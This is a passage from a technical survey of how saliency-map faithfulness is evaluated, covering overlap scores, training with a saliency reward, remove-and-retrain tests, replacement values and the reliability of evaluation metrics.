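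Some similarly accurate convolutional networks still differed. ConvNeXt-Tiny and RegNetY-1.6GF were both 81% to 82% accurate, but the peak fell inside the box 68% of the time for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 89% for RegNetY-1.6GF. Bang and colleagues read this as a difference in the models' reasoning. It could equally be that the attribution method works better on one design than the other, since Nishankar and colleagues found in their 2026 benchmark that the same method can succeed on one network and fail on another.

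A comparison of two other convolutional networks adds to this concern. With gradient maps, a small MobileNet with 63% accuracy scored 78% on the pointing game, while ResNeSt-269e, with 85% accuracy, scored 45%. In Nishankar and colleagues' sample of ImageNet photographs, the boxes covered 59% of the image on average, so a random point would probably have done better than 45%. A poor gradient map is a more likely explanation than one of the more accurate networks systematically avoiding the objects it identifies.

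The two overlap scores ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.902, and Bang and colleagues call them interchangeable for relative comparisons. Part of this correlation may come from broad differences between architectures, such as transformers scoring low on both metrics. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026), however, stresses that IoU, the pointing game and energy scores measure different kinds of agreement. A high correlation between the two overlap scores also can't validate the maps, because both scores are computed from the same map and would share its errors.

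Explanation alignment showed no correlation with how well the networks transferred to CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures with different classes. Bang and colleagues had expected models that reason as people do to adapt better to a new task. To test this, they kept each network's internal representation and trained a simple classifier on it with one example per class. The result counts against using the score to predict generalization, though the test was narrow. CIFAR-100 pictures usually contain a single object, so a network that relies on backgrounds may not have been disadvantaged much.

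Others have since used graded human maps in place of boxes. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) takes the rank correlation between a model's map and a human map, and divides the average by how well people agree with each other:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\text{mean correlation between model and human maps}}{\text{mean correlation between different people's maps}}$$

This score doesn't require thresholding the map into a set of pixels, and a value of 1 means that the model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that a network trained with a loss based on optimal transport was more aligned with people than a ResNet50 trained specifically to match human maps. It also cites a drop in alignment among recent models as a reason to ensure that models are accurate for the right reasons. The score measures agreement better than IoU with a box,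 but it depends just as much on the map being faithful.

### Overlap as a training reward

Training models to get high overlap scores seems natural if a high score means that a model is reasoning well. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) did this with vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text. Such a model may write out a sensible chain of reasoning while its answer depends on an irrelevant part of the picture, or hardly on the picture at all.

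To get a map, the method follows the model's attention from the answer back to the written reasoning, and from the reasoning back to the image. It uses the combined weights to estimate how much each image patch contributed directly to the words of the answer. The saliency reward is the map's energy score for a box people drew around the relevant region, and Gong and colleagues add it to two other rewards:

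$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{saliency}}$$

Of the other two rewards, one is 1 if the answer is correct and the other is 1 if the response has the required format; each is otherwise 0. During training, the model writes eight responses to each question, and the algorithm makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. Gong and colleagues first used ordinary fine-tuning on about 273,000 examples of written reasoning, then trained the model with these rewards on about 8,000 questions.

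The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The last column is the average over nine visual question answering benchmarks.

| Training | Energy in the box | Peak in the box | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 19.3% | 24.5% | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning on written reasoning | 23.7% | 29.0% | 66.0 |
| Rewards for accuracy and format only | 25.3% | 32.6% | 67.1 |
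| All three rewards | 30.1% | 38.6% | 68.6 |

Adding the saliency reward to training raised the benchmark average by 1.5 points. More than half of this gain came from SalBench, which tests whether models can find the odd one out among similar shapes or objects. Training on the saliency reward alone gave an average of 68.0, slightly better than training for accuracy and format. In a reimplementation on a newer model, *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) describes the saliency reward as zero for badly formatted responses, so it still enforces the format.

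The gain in performance is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the model now reasons more faithfully. Training rewarded the energy score directly, so the overlap scores had to rise if training worked. A model can raise its reward by relying more on the boxed region, but it might also do so by sending information about the rest of the picture along indirect routes, which the map doesn't count. Gong and colleagues cite earlier findings that indirect contributions are minor, and their map did well in deletion and insertion tests on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. But rewarding a score computed from the map could still make the map less faithful than it was before training.

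Gong and colleagues did run one experiment that doesn't depend on the map. They added noise either inside or outside the boxes and measured how much accuracy each model lost. If Saliency-R1 relies more on the boxed region, noise inside it should reduce its accuracy more than the original model's, and noise outside should reduce it less. They report both effects, but their accuracies support only the first, because Saliency-R1 lost at least as much accuracy as the original model in every noise condition. Saliency-R1 was still more accurate on clean pictures, at 74.4% compared with 70.8%.

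The model's 74.4% accuracy also shows that overlap and correct answers are only loosely connected. The peak fell inside the box for only 38.6% of the questions in the same test set, so the model must have answered at least 35.8% of the questions correctly with the peak outside it.

In a user study, 12 volunteers rated how coherent and relevant the maps were for ten questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.6 for the original model and 4.5 for Saliency-R1. These ratings measure plausibility, which the reward was designed to increase, but Gong and colleagues take the higher average as evidence of better interpretability.

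Something other than better use of the right regions could also explain the benchmark gains. The forum review *qapr 3 interpretability guided training of neural nets* discusses findings that training on random saliency labels can help too, and guesses that such labels help by making the model respond more smoothly to its input. However, *From Attribution to Action* provides evidence that low-quality supervision of maps can make a model worse. Gong and colleagues didn't train a version with randomly placed boxes. If that version improved as much as Saliency-R1 did, the benefit couldn't come from teaching the model where people would look.

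## Does removal measure the model or the damage?

Covering the faucet in a photograph with a black square hides the faucet, but it also adds something that was probably absent from the network's training data. The score for "sink" may fall because this out-of-distribution input disrupts the network, even if the network never used the faucet.

In the six-patch example, suppose the model still ignores patch 3 in the intact image, but blanking that patch disrupts the model and lowers its score by 0.4. Scores can't fall below 0. Removing patches in Map A's order now gives scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0, so Map A's deletion mean improves from 0.57 to 0.46. Map B's stays at 0.20 because its score reaches 0 before patch 3 is removed.

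Suppose a third map is like Map A but highlights patch 4 instead of patch 3. Both maps highlight one unused patch and miss the decisive one, and without the disruption they tie at 0.57. With the disruption, the third map scores 0.51 and ranks below Map A. This difference is unrelated to how the model handled the original image.

### Retraining on the damaged pictures

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to make the damage familiar. Their test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", works as follows:

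1. Compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-scored 10% of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures, and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. The faster the accuracy falls, the better the attribution method.

A network retrained on the altered pictures has seen grey pixels throughout its training, so they should no longer disrupt it. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with grey. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the photographs, and most of the ordinary network's drop came from the unfamiliar grey.

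"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three datasets and trained five networks for each condition. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of the pixels at every level of removal, and no better than an edge detector. Without retraining, the same three methods had appeared to work. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two related methods, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, far outperformed the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them.

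### What a retrained network can show

One objection to ROAR is that it tests retrained models instead of the network that the maps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR's scores therefore indicate how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original, but they argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may carry the same information. They expect to detect such redundancy by removing more and more pixels, as a deletion curve does.

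This reply is weakest for spurious correlations. Suppose that in the six-patch model's training set, either the object or patch 5 predicts the label on its own. The model relies mostly on patch 5, and Map B correctly ranks it first. ROAR removes patch 5 from every picture and trains a new network, which learns to use the object instead. The new network is as accurate as the original, so patch 5 looks unimportant even though the original model relied on it most.

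The artificial data with which Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR raises a similar problem. Each example has 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

and the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so only four features carry information about the label. All 16 contain the shared noise $\eta$. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they call the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until the informative features began to go. They take this as evidence that the test without retraining had wrongly rewarded a bad ranking.

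But the fitted model does use the 12 features. The least-squares weights are roughly proportional to

$$\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{d}\,\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{d}}$$

which is generally non-zero for every feature. The uninformative ones are suppressors that help the model cancel $\eta$. Removing them harms this model, but a retrained one recovers because the four informative features are enough to cancel the noise among themselves. In this case the cheaper test measured the model correctly and ROAR measured the data. ROAR is a sensible test for someone who wants to know which features carry information that nothing else can replace, but that is a different question from what a particular network used.

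ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a new network can fill in scattered gaps from the surrounding pixels, but it can't fill in a large solid hole. A coarse map may therefore score better than a precise one. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an example on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Its own method scored slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM and Fong and colleagues' masks, and smoothing its maps removed the difference. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and the test designed to improve on it.

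### When the hole gives the answer away

That newer test responds to a different fault in ROAR. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR cuts it out, leaving a hole in its place. The new network can infer the label from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays perfect and ROAR gives the good map the worst possible score.

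Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the masks alone reveal about the class of a picture in CIFAR-10. They trained a network on only the masks, which are black-and-white images showing which pixels a map had selected. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, the network classified almost 80% of the pictures correctly, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. A ROAR score for such a method may therefore measure very little about the pixels that remain.

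They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered picture, then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test is supposed to measure the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the information in the shape of the removed region. If a network can tell exactly which pixels are missing, the third term is zero and does not offset the second. Missing pixels are easy to identify when they are all the same grey.

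ROAD ("remove and debias") makes removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some of the neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognize the averages.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most relevant pixels first, and again by removing the least relevant first. The table gives the rank correlations between the results of different tests.

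| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, the rankings from the two orders of removal were unrelated. The SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the other. With the new replacement, it came first in both orders and the VarGrad version came last. Hooker and colleagues had instead found VarGrad far better than SmoothGrad. Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is no longer necessary. Skipping it cuts the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes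 to 33 seconds and lets researchers test the original network instead of a retrained one.

The second row of the table suggests that leakage isn't the whole explanation. The network there wasn't retrained, so it had no chance to learn to predict the class from the shape of the removed region, yet its two rankings disagreed just as badly when a fixed colour filled that region. Distribution shift is the likelier cause in this case, although an ordinary classifier might still recognise a dog from a dog-shaped hole.

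Better agreement between two tests also doesn't show that the new rankings are right, because both tests can have the same fault. Replacing pixels with an average of their neighbours restores much of what the test was meant to remove, especially in smooth areas. If a classifier relies on snow, filling a small gap in the snow from its surroundings puts snow back, and the test will rate that part of the background as unimportant.

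### Teaching the model what a gap means

Another way to accustom the classifier to missing parts is to fine-tune it on randomly masked inputs, as F-Fidelity does before running the removal test. Because the masks are random and don't depend on an attribution map, the network can't learn to infer the class from their shape, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every attribution method. It still differs from the network in use, though fine-tuning should change it less than retraining from scratch.

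Peter Hase and colleagues argued in 2021 for training models on masked inputs from the start, so that the model people use can also handle the inputs in a removal test. Their argument, as summarized in *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024), is that a network's output on an unfamiliar input depends on accidents such as its random starting weights, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect.

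Some language models learn from masked text anyway. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs. During training, software hides each token with some probability and the model learns to restore the hidden ones. The share of hidden tokens varies from none to all of them. Masking word $i$ therefore produces the kind of input the model has practised on, and the word's importance for an output $y$ is the drop in its score,

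$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(\mathbf{x}) - \ell_y(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}$ is the text with that word masked. An earlier paper from 2024, also led by Madsen, introduced masks during fine-tuning. The newer work moves them into pretraining, on the argument that fine-tuning can only rearrange what a model has already learned.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that no test applied after training can guarantee valid removals for a model that never learned what "missing" means. Training the model with masking is the most complete answer to the out-of-distribution objection, because the model tested is also the one deployed. However, this can reduce performance. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B is within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect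 of masking, since Steerling-8B has other interpretability constraints too.

Random masks also don't cover every removal test equally well. Hiding a random third of the words in a film review will usually leave some praise or criticism visible. A deletion test hides exactly the words that carry the opinion, which random masking rarely does. The model may also guess a masked word from its context, so a predictable word can get a low score even if the model relied on it when it was present.

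### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

Researchers who test an ordinary network still have to choose a replacement value. In a study released in December 2025, Picard and colleagues compared 11 options. Some added noise, some filled the region with a single value, some used local averages or shuffled pixels, and some kept only some of the image's frequencies. The study used these options to test more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

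The deletion rankings changed a good deal with the replacement value, including for a vision transformer, so a researcher could favour a method by choosing a value that suits it. The insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't count this in insertion's favour. They measured how unfamiliar each altered picture was by its distance from the nearest training picture in the network's internal representation. On average, pictures that were far out of distribution contributed 80% of the insertion score and 20% of the deletion score. They suspect that insertion mainly rewards maps that quickly turn a meaningless picture into a familiar one, whatever the starting picture looks like.

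This only partly supports the earlier preference for deletion. Deletion uses images that stay closer to real pictures, but its score depends more on the replacement value.

Even in a linear model, which feature matters more depends on how the features are perturbed. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 5)$, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 5, so $x_2$ matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by 1.5 on average for $x_1$ and by 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ matters more. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives $(3, 5)$, which agrees with the first test, while the gradient gives $(3, 1)$, which agrees with the second. Picard and colleagues derive the general result for linear models that replacement by zero favours Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion, while added noise favours the gradient and SmoothGrad.

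A good replacement value should remove information and still leave a picture that resembles the training data. Picard and colleagues found that the existing values that removed more information also made the pictures look less like the training data. For most of the values, a picture containing nothing else wasn't neutral either, because the network confidently assigned it a class.

Image generators can fill a removed region realistically, but they can also put back the evidence that was removed. If a classifier recognizes a husky by the snow around it and the test removes the background, the generator will paint new snow in its place. If the test removes the dog instead, the generator may paint snow there too, which adds to the evidence. Picard and colleagues conclude that a generated background works only if the classifier doesn't rely on the background, which evaluators shouldn't assume.

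One proposal is to design the replacement separately for each network. An optimizer searches for a natural-looking picture that brings all the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero, so that the final layer receives only zeros. This picture balanced removing information and staying familiar to the network better than the other replacements did. However, a deletion test pastes pieces of the picture into a photograph, and the pieces may produce activations even if the whole picture does not.

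### The same question in breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested removal on a classifier that labels breast scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The classifier is a vision transformer, so they could also remove a patch by attention masking, which stops the other patches from using it and needs no replacement value. The table gives deletion scores on 116 test scans; lower scores are better.

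| Map | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that skips the averaging of gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention across layers.

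With black patches, whose value lay far outside the range of the scans, all the methods score about the same as a random map. A classifier that gave the same output for every damaged scan would average about 1/3 over the three classes, because its three probabilities add up to 1. The scores in the black column are all close to 1/3, which suggests that the classifier's output barely changed after the first few black patches, so the order of removal hardly mattered.

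Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement, but their results support a narrower claim, that the replacement mainly determines whether the test can distinguish good maps from random ones. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the best two in every column, and the differences between them were well within the margins of error. Attention masking separated good maps from random ones most clearly, and Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled form of removal. However, a transformer that has always received every patch may still respond oddly when some are missing, so wider separation alone doesn't prove that the test is valid.

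The study also shows that a fair test must give every method the same information. Grad-CAM explains a chosen class, while a plain attention map is the same for every class. To compare them, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, and Gradient Attention Rollout's from 0.336 to 0.409. The last layer's plain attention map scored 0.407. Much of the original lead therefore came from using class information. Poolpol and colleagues say the score can also depend on the size of the removed patches and on whether the test tracks the predicted or the true class, but they didn't vary either.

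The classifier was right on only 57% of the scans. A map can describe a poor classifier faithfully, so the low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison. But the comparison used one small test set and one network, and its result may not hold for more accurate classifiers.

### Maps that an optimizer builds for the test

If removal scores measure faithfulness, the best map should be the one with the best score, and software can search for it directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does this by training a second network to rank the pixels from the classifier's internal representations. For each training picture, the software keeps a randomly chosen number of top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest, and adjusts the second network so that the classifier stays confident in its original prediction. Once trained, the method, called Ra-NEM, produces a map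 in about four milliseconds.

The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Averaged over four classifiers, Ra-NEM scored 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It came first on three of the classifiers and fifth on VGG16. The test used black replacements for deletion and blurred ones for insertion, and Ra-NEM had been trained with both, as well as with random replacements.

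Møller and colleagues argue that training with several replacements and random numbers of pixels makes the result less dependent on any one version of the test. In a separate check on one classifier, Ra-NEM outperformed RISE and Integrated Gradients whether pixels were replaced with noise, black or blur. This check again used only the kinds of replacement from training. Testing with a replacement not used in training, such as ROAD's, would have been more informative.

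They also report that Ra-NEM passes the randomization check and infer that it hasn't simply learned to trace the object. That doesn't follow, because the second network works from the classifier's representations. Scrambling the classifier would therefore scramble the map even if the second network had learned to trace objects.

Even a perfect optimizer can find a ranking that is best at every step only if the best sets of features are nested, with each set containing all the smaller ones. Suppose a model outputs 1 if features $a$ and $b$ are both present, 0.5 if only $c$ is present, and 0 if only $a$ or only $b$ is. The best single feature is $c$, but the best pair is $a$ and $b$, so no ranking can be best at both steps. Møller and colleagues accept that nesting is unrealistic for many models, but reply that any method that produces a single heatmap also assumes it.

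Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimized the insertion score to see what it rewards. Their optimizer works on each picture separately. It searches for five nested masks that keep from 10% to 90% of the picture and make the class score as high as possible, then averages them into a map. To check how the network reached its answer, they proceed in three steps:

1. On the intact picture, switch off channels in one of the last layers, always choosing the one whose loss hurts the prediction most, until the class probability has halved.
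2. Compute the map's insertion score $A$ with the network intact.
3. Switch off the same channels and compute the score again, which gives $A_{-S}$.

The ratio $\rho = A_{-S}/A$ is the share of the score that remains. If the restored pixels work through the same channels as the intact image, $\rho$ should be low. The table gives results for a ResNet50 on ImageNet.

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | $\rho$ |
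|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| Optimized freely | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| Optimized under a constraint | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |

The freely optimized maps look like scattered fragments but have by far the best insertion score. They keep 82% of that score when the channels that supported the original prediction are switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any method. Zhang and McMillan conclude that the network reaches the same answer by another route, which they call pathway rerouting.

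They also started the optimizer from an all-black picture, which contains no evidence for any class. It still got the ResNet50 to predict the requested class for 97.1% of the targets by choosing where to keep the black and where to show the replacement. A mask can thus create a pattern that the network responds to, just as the hole left by removed pixels can reveal a label in ROAR.

The constrained version blocks any optimizer step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the intact picture. It produced the requested class from a black picture for only 0.1% of the targets, but still beat Grad-CAM on insertion. Zhang and McMillan conclude that control over the output is necessary for a faithful map but not sufficient, because the control must also work through the computation that produced the original prediction.

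There is strong evidence that free optimization exploits the test, particularly the black pictures. The ratio $\rho$ is harder to interpret. Free optimization may raise the class score so much that the probability stays near 1 even after important channels are masked, which would raise $\rho$ without an entirely new route. On a transformer, where Zhang and McMillan masked patches instead of channels, the freely optimized maps had a ratio of 0.453, slightly lower than the ratios for two established methods. Zhang and McMillan also say that ROAD's replacement method might limit rerouting, but they tested only black, blurred and single-colour replacements.

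Møller and colleagues didn't measure $\rho$, so it's unclear whether Ra-NEM has the same fault. Ra-NEM's second network has to learn one rule for all pictures, which makes it harder to build a special pattern for each. Its result also depends on its deletion scores, and the freely optimized maps did badly on deletion.

### Comparing with equal damage

An easier precaution is to remove the same amount from elsewhere in the input and compare the effects. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) use this control in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, which tests software that flags unusual events in surveillance video. They describe each video as a graph of people, actions and outcomes, delete part of the graph, and have a generator rebuild the detector's input from what remains. Deleting the chains that lead to an outcome changed the scores of all six detectors far more than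 deleting the same number of random items, although both deletions altered the input by about the same amount.

They also warn that a generator can create the contrast it is supposed to measure, so they trained theirs only to reconstruct the input. But they trained the graph's internal code to change sharply when an outcome chain is missing, and without that training the two kinds of deletion had indistinguishable effects. They therefore interpret the change in score as dependence on whatever the graph contributes to the rebuilt input, and don't claim to have removed a concept cleanly.

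For a heatmap, the equivalent control is to blank a region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the picture. This would have revealed the problem with the black patches in the breast scans, where any damage had about the same effect. It wouldn't detect the fault in the six-patch example, because only patch 3 causes the disruption and blanking patch 4 causes no drop. Repeating the test with other replacement values might detect it, since a drop that appears with black but disappears with blur, noise and neighbouring colours probably comes from the black.

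## Do the metrics agree, and do they hold for a single map?

Two removal tests meant to measure faithfulness can rank the same methods differently because one replaces the removed pixels with black and the other blurs them. Researchers still often treat metrics with the same stated target as interchangeable, and readers take a method's average score over thousands of images as a reason to trust its map for a new image.

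### Reliability and validity

Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is reliable but not valid. Validity requires reliability, so a scale that shows a different weight every minute can't be valid either.

Tomsett and colleagues point out that nobody can test the validity of a saliency metric directly without the correct maps. But its reliability can be tested on any network. They treat the network as the person taking a set of psychological tests. Each attribution method is one of the tests, each image is a rater who administers all of them, and the metric supplies the marks. They check three kinds of consistency:

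- Inter-rater reliability is high if the metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image.
- Inter-method reliability is high if the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image.
- Internal consistency is high if different metrics agree about which of a method's maps are good.

Psychologists also check whether a repeated test gives the same result. Tomsett and colleagues skip this check because their network and methods give identical output every time.

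### One network and 10,000 images

The experiment used one convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, that classified 86% of the test pictures correctly. It compared four attribution methods, with an edge detector as a baseline: the size of the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation. There were three metrics: AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first, AOPC with the least relevant removed first, and the correlation between each pixel's score and the drop caused by removing it. Each metric had two versions, one replacing pixels with the dataset's mean colour and the other with random colours.

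To measure inter-rater reliability, they used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The table gives the results on all 10,000 test images, with AOPC computed over 100 removed pixels, about a tenth of each picture.

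| Metric | Mean colour | Random colours | Mean colour, edge detector included | Random colours, edge detector included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The highest value, 0.48, is partly due to the edge detector, which usually ranked low when the most relevant pixels were removed first. Without the edge detector, the highest value is 0.37.

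A simple case shows what these numbers mean. Suppose there are only two methods, and one of them scores better on a share $p$ of a large number of images. Two randomly chosen images then disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, compared with 1/2 by chance, so

$$\alpha = 1 - 4p(1-p) = (2p-1)^2$$

If one method wins on 60% of the images, alpha is 0.04. At 80% it is 0.36, and at about 90% it reaches 0.65. A metric with a low alpha can therefore still identify the better method on average, but someone who uses that method will get the lower-scoring map for a substantial minority of images.

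A low alpha also doesn't prove that the metric is at fault, because a method can be better on some inputs than on others. The gradient method, for example, can work well on some inputs but fails where the model's output has levelled off, and a perfect metric would rank it lower there. Either way, the average score doesn't show which map is right for a particular image.

### Why the rankings reversed

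When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input scored best if they were replaced with the mean colour, and SHAP scored best if they were replaced with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best, and gradient times input scored worst. An edge detector doesn't use the network at all, so a metric that ranks it at the top is not measuring what the network used.

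Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. Edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and painting these areas with the mean colour removes little that the network needs, so such maps do well when the least relevant pixels are painted first. They do badly when the most relevant pixels are painted first, because painting all the pixels along an edge changes its contrast but leaves the edge visible. Random colours destroy edges more thoroughly, and the edge-like maps did score better with them.

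The second cause is negative scores, which gradient times input and SHAP both produce. A negative score means a pixel counts against the predicted class, so removing it should raise the network's confidence. But the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the pictures, which left almost no room for a rise. On the 1,600 pictures where its confidence was at most 80%, both methods beat a random order. "Least relevant first" is also ambiguous for these maps, since it could mean starting with the most negative pixels, as in this experiment, or with those closest to zero.

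The next table shows how well pairs of metrics agreed about each method's maps. The signs are adjusted so that a positive number always means the two metrics agree about which maps are good.

| Metrics compared | Gradient | Gradient times input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation and most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Correlation and least relevant first | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
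| Most and least relevant first | −0.28 | −0.53 | −0.77 | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| Most relevant first, mean and random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

For SHAP, the two orders of removal give nearly opposite results. A likely reason is that the network loses confidence in some pictures whatever is removed, so their maps score well when the most relevant pixels go first and badly when the least relevant do. The inter-method results fit this explanation. With the most relevant pixels removed first, the scores of the four methods had an average correlation of 0.47 to 0.67 across images, so part of each score seems to depend on the picture, not the map. Frog pictures, for instance, generally got better scores in this order and worse ones in the other. Comparing deletion scores between pictures is therefore a misleading way to judge which has the better map.

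Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one task, and they say their results don't apply to saliency metrics in general. But the experiment shows that these metrics can be unreliable, which is a reason to check them on each new model and dataset.

### Telling a real map from a random one

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, found similar conflicts in text. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME's map ranked last of four on sufficiency but first on another metric, the share of words that must be removed before the predicted label changes.

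To choose between metrics, they define diagnosticity, the probability that a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two maps. If $u \succ v$ means that map $u$ is more faithful than map $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ scores it as more faithful, then

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Estimating $D(F)$ requires pairs of maps in which one is known to be more faithful. Chan and colleagues pair a map from a real attribution method with random scores, assuming that the real map is almost always more faithful. If the assumption fails for a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs, the estimate of $D(F)$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$.

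They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers. The table gives the averages over the datasets and the approximate number of model runs each metric needs per text.

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (adding words in order) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
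| Correlation of word scores with the model's output | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are accurate and need little computation. The metric in the last row scores far below the 50% expected from a coin toss because most pairs tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Ties are common because the metric can only be 0 or 1, and removing one word rarely changes the label.

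Even the best metric scored the random map at least as well as the real one in almost a quarter of the pairs. That is a high error rate for a claim about a single text, especially since telling two real methods apart should be harder than telling a real map from a random one. The error rate matters much less for an average over many texts. If a metric is right 75% of the time and its errors are independent, it will almost always score the real map higher in most of 100 texts, but averaging cancels only random errors. Removal metrics may also look somewhat better here than they are, because one of the methods behind the real maps scores each word by deleting it.

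### Small changes and large ones

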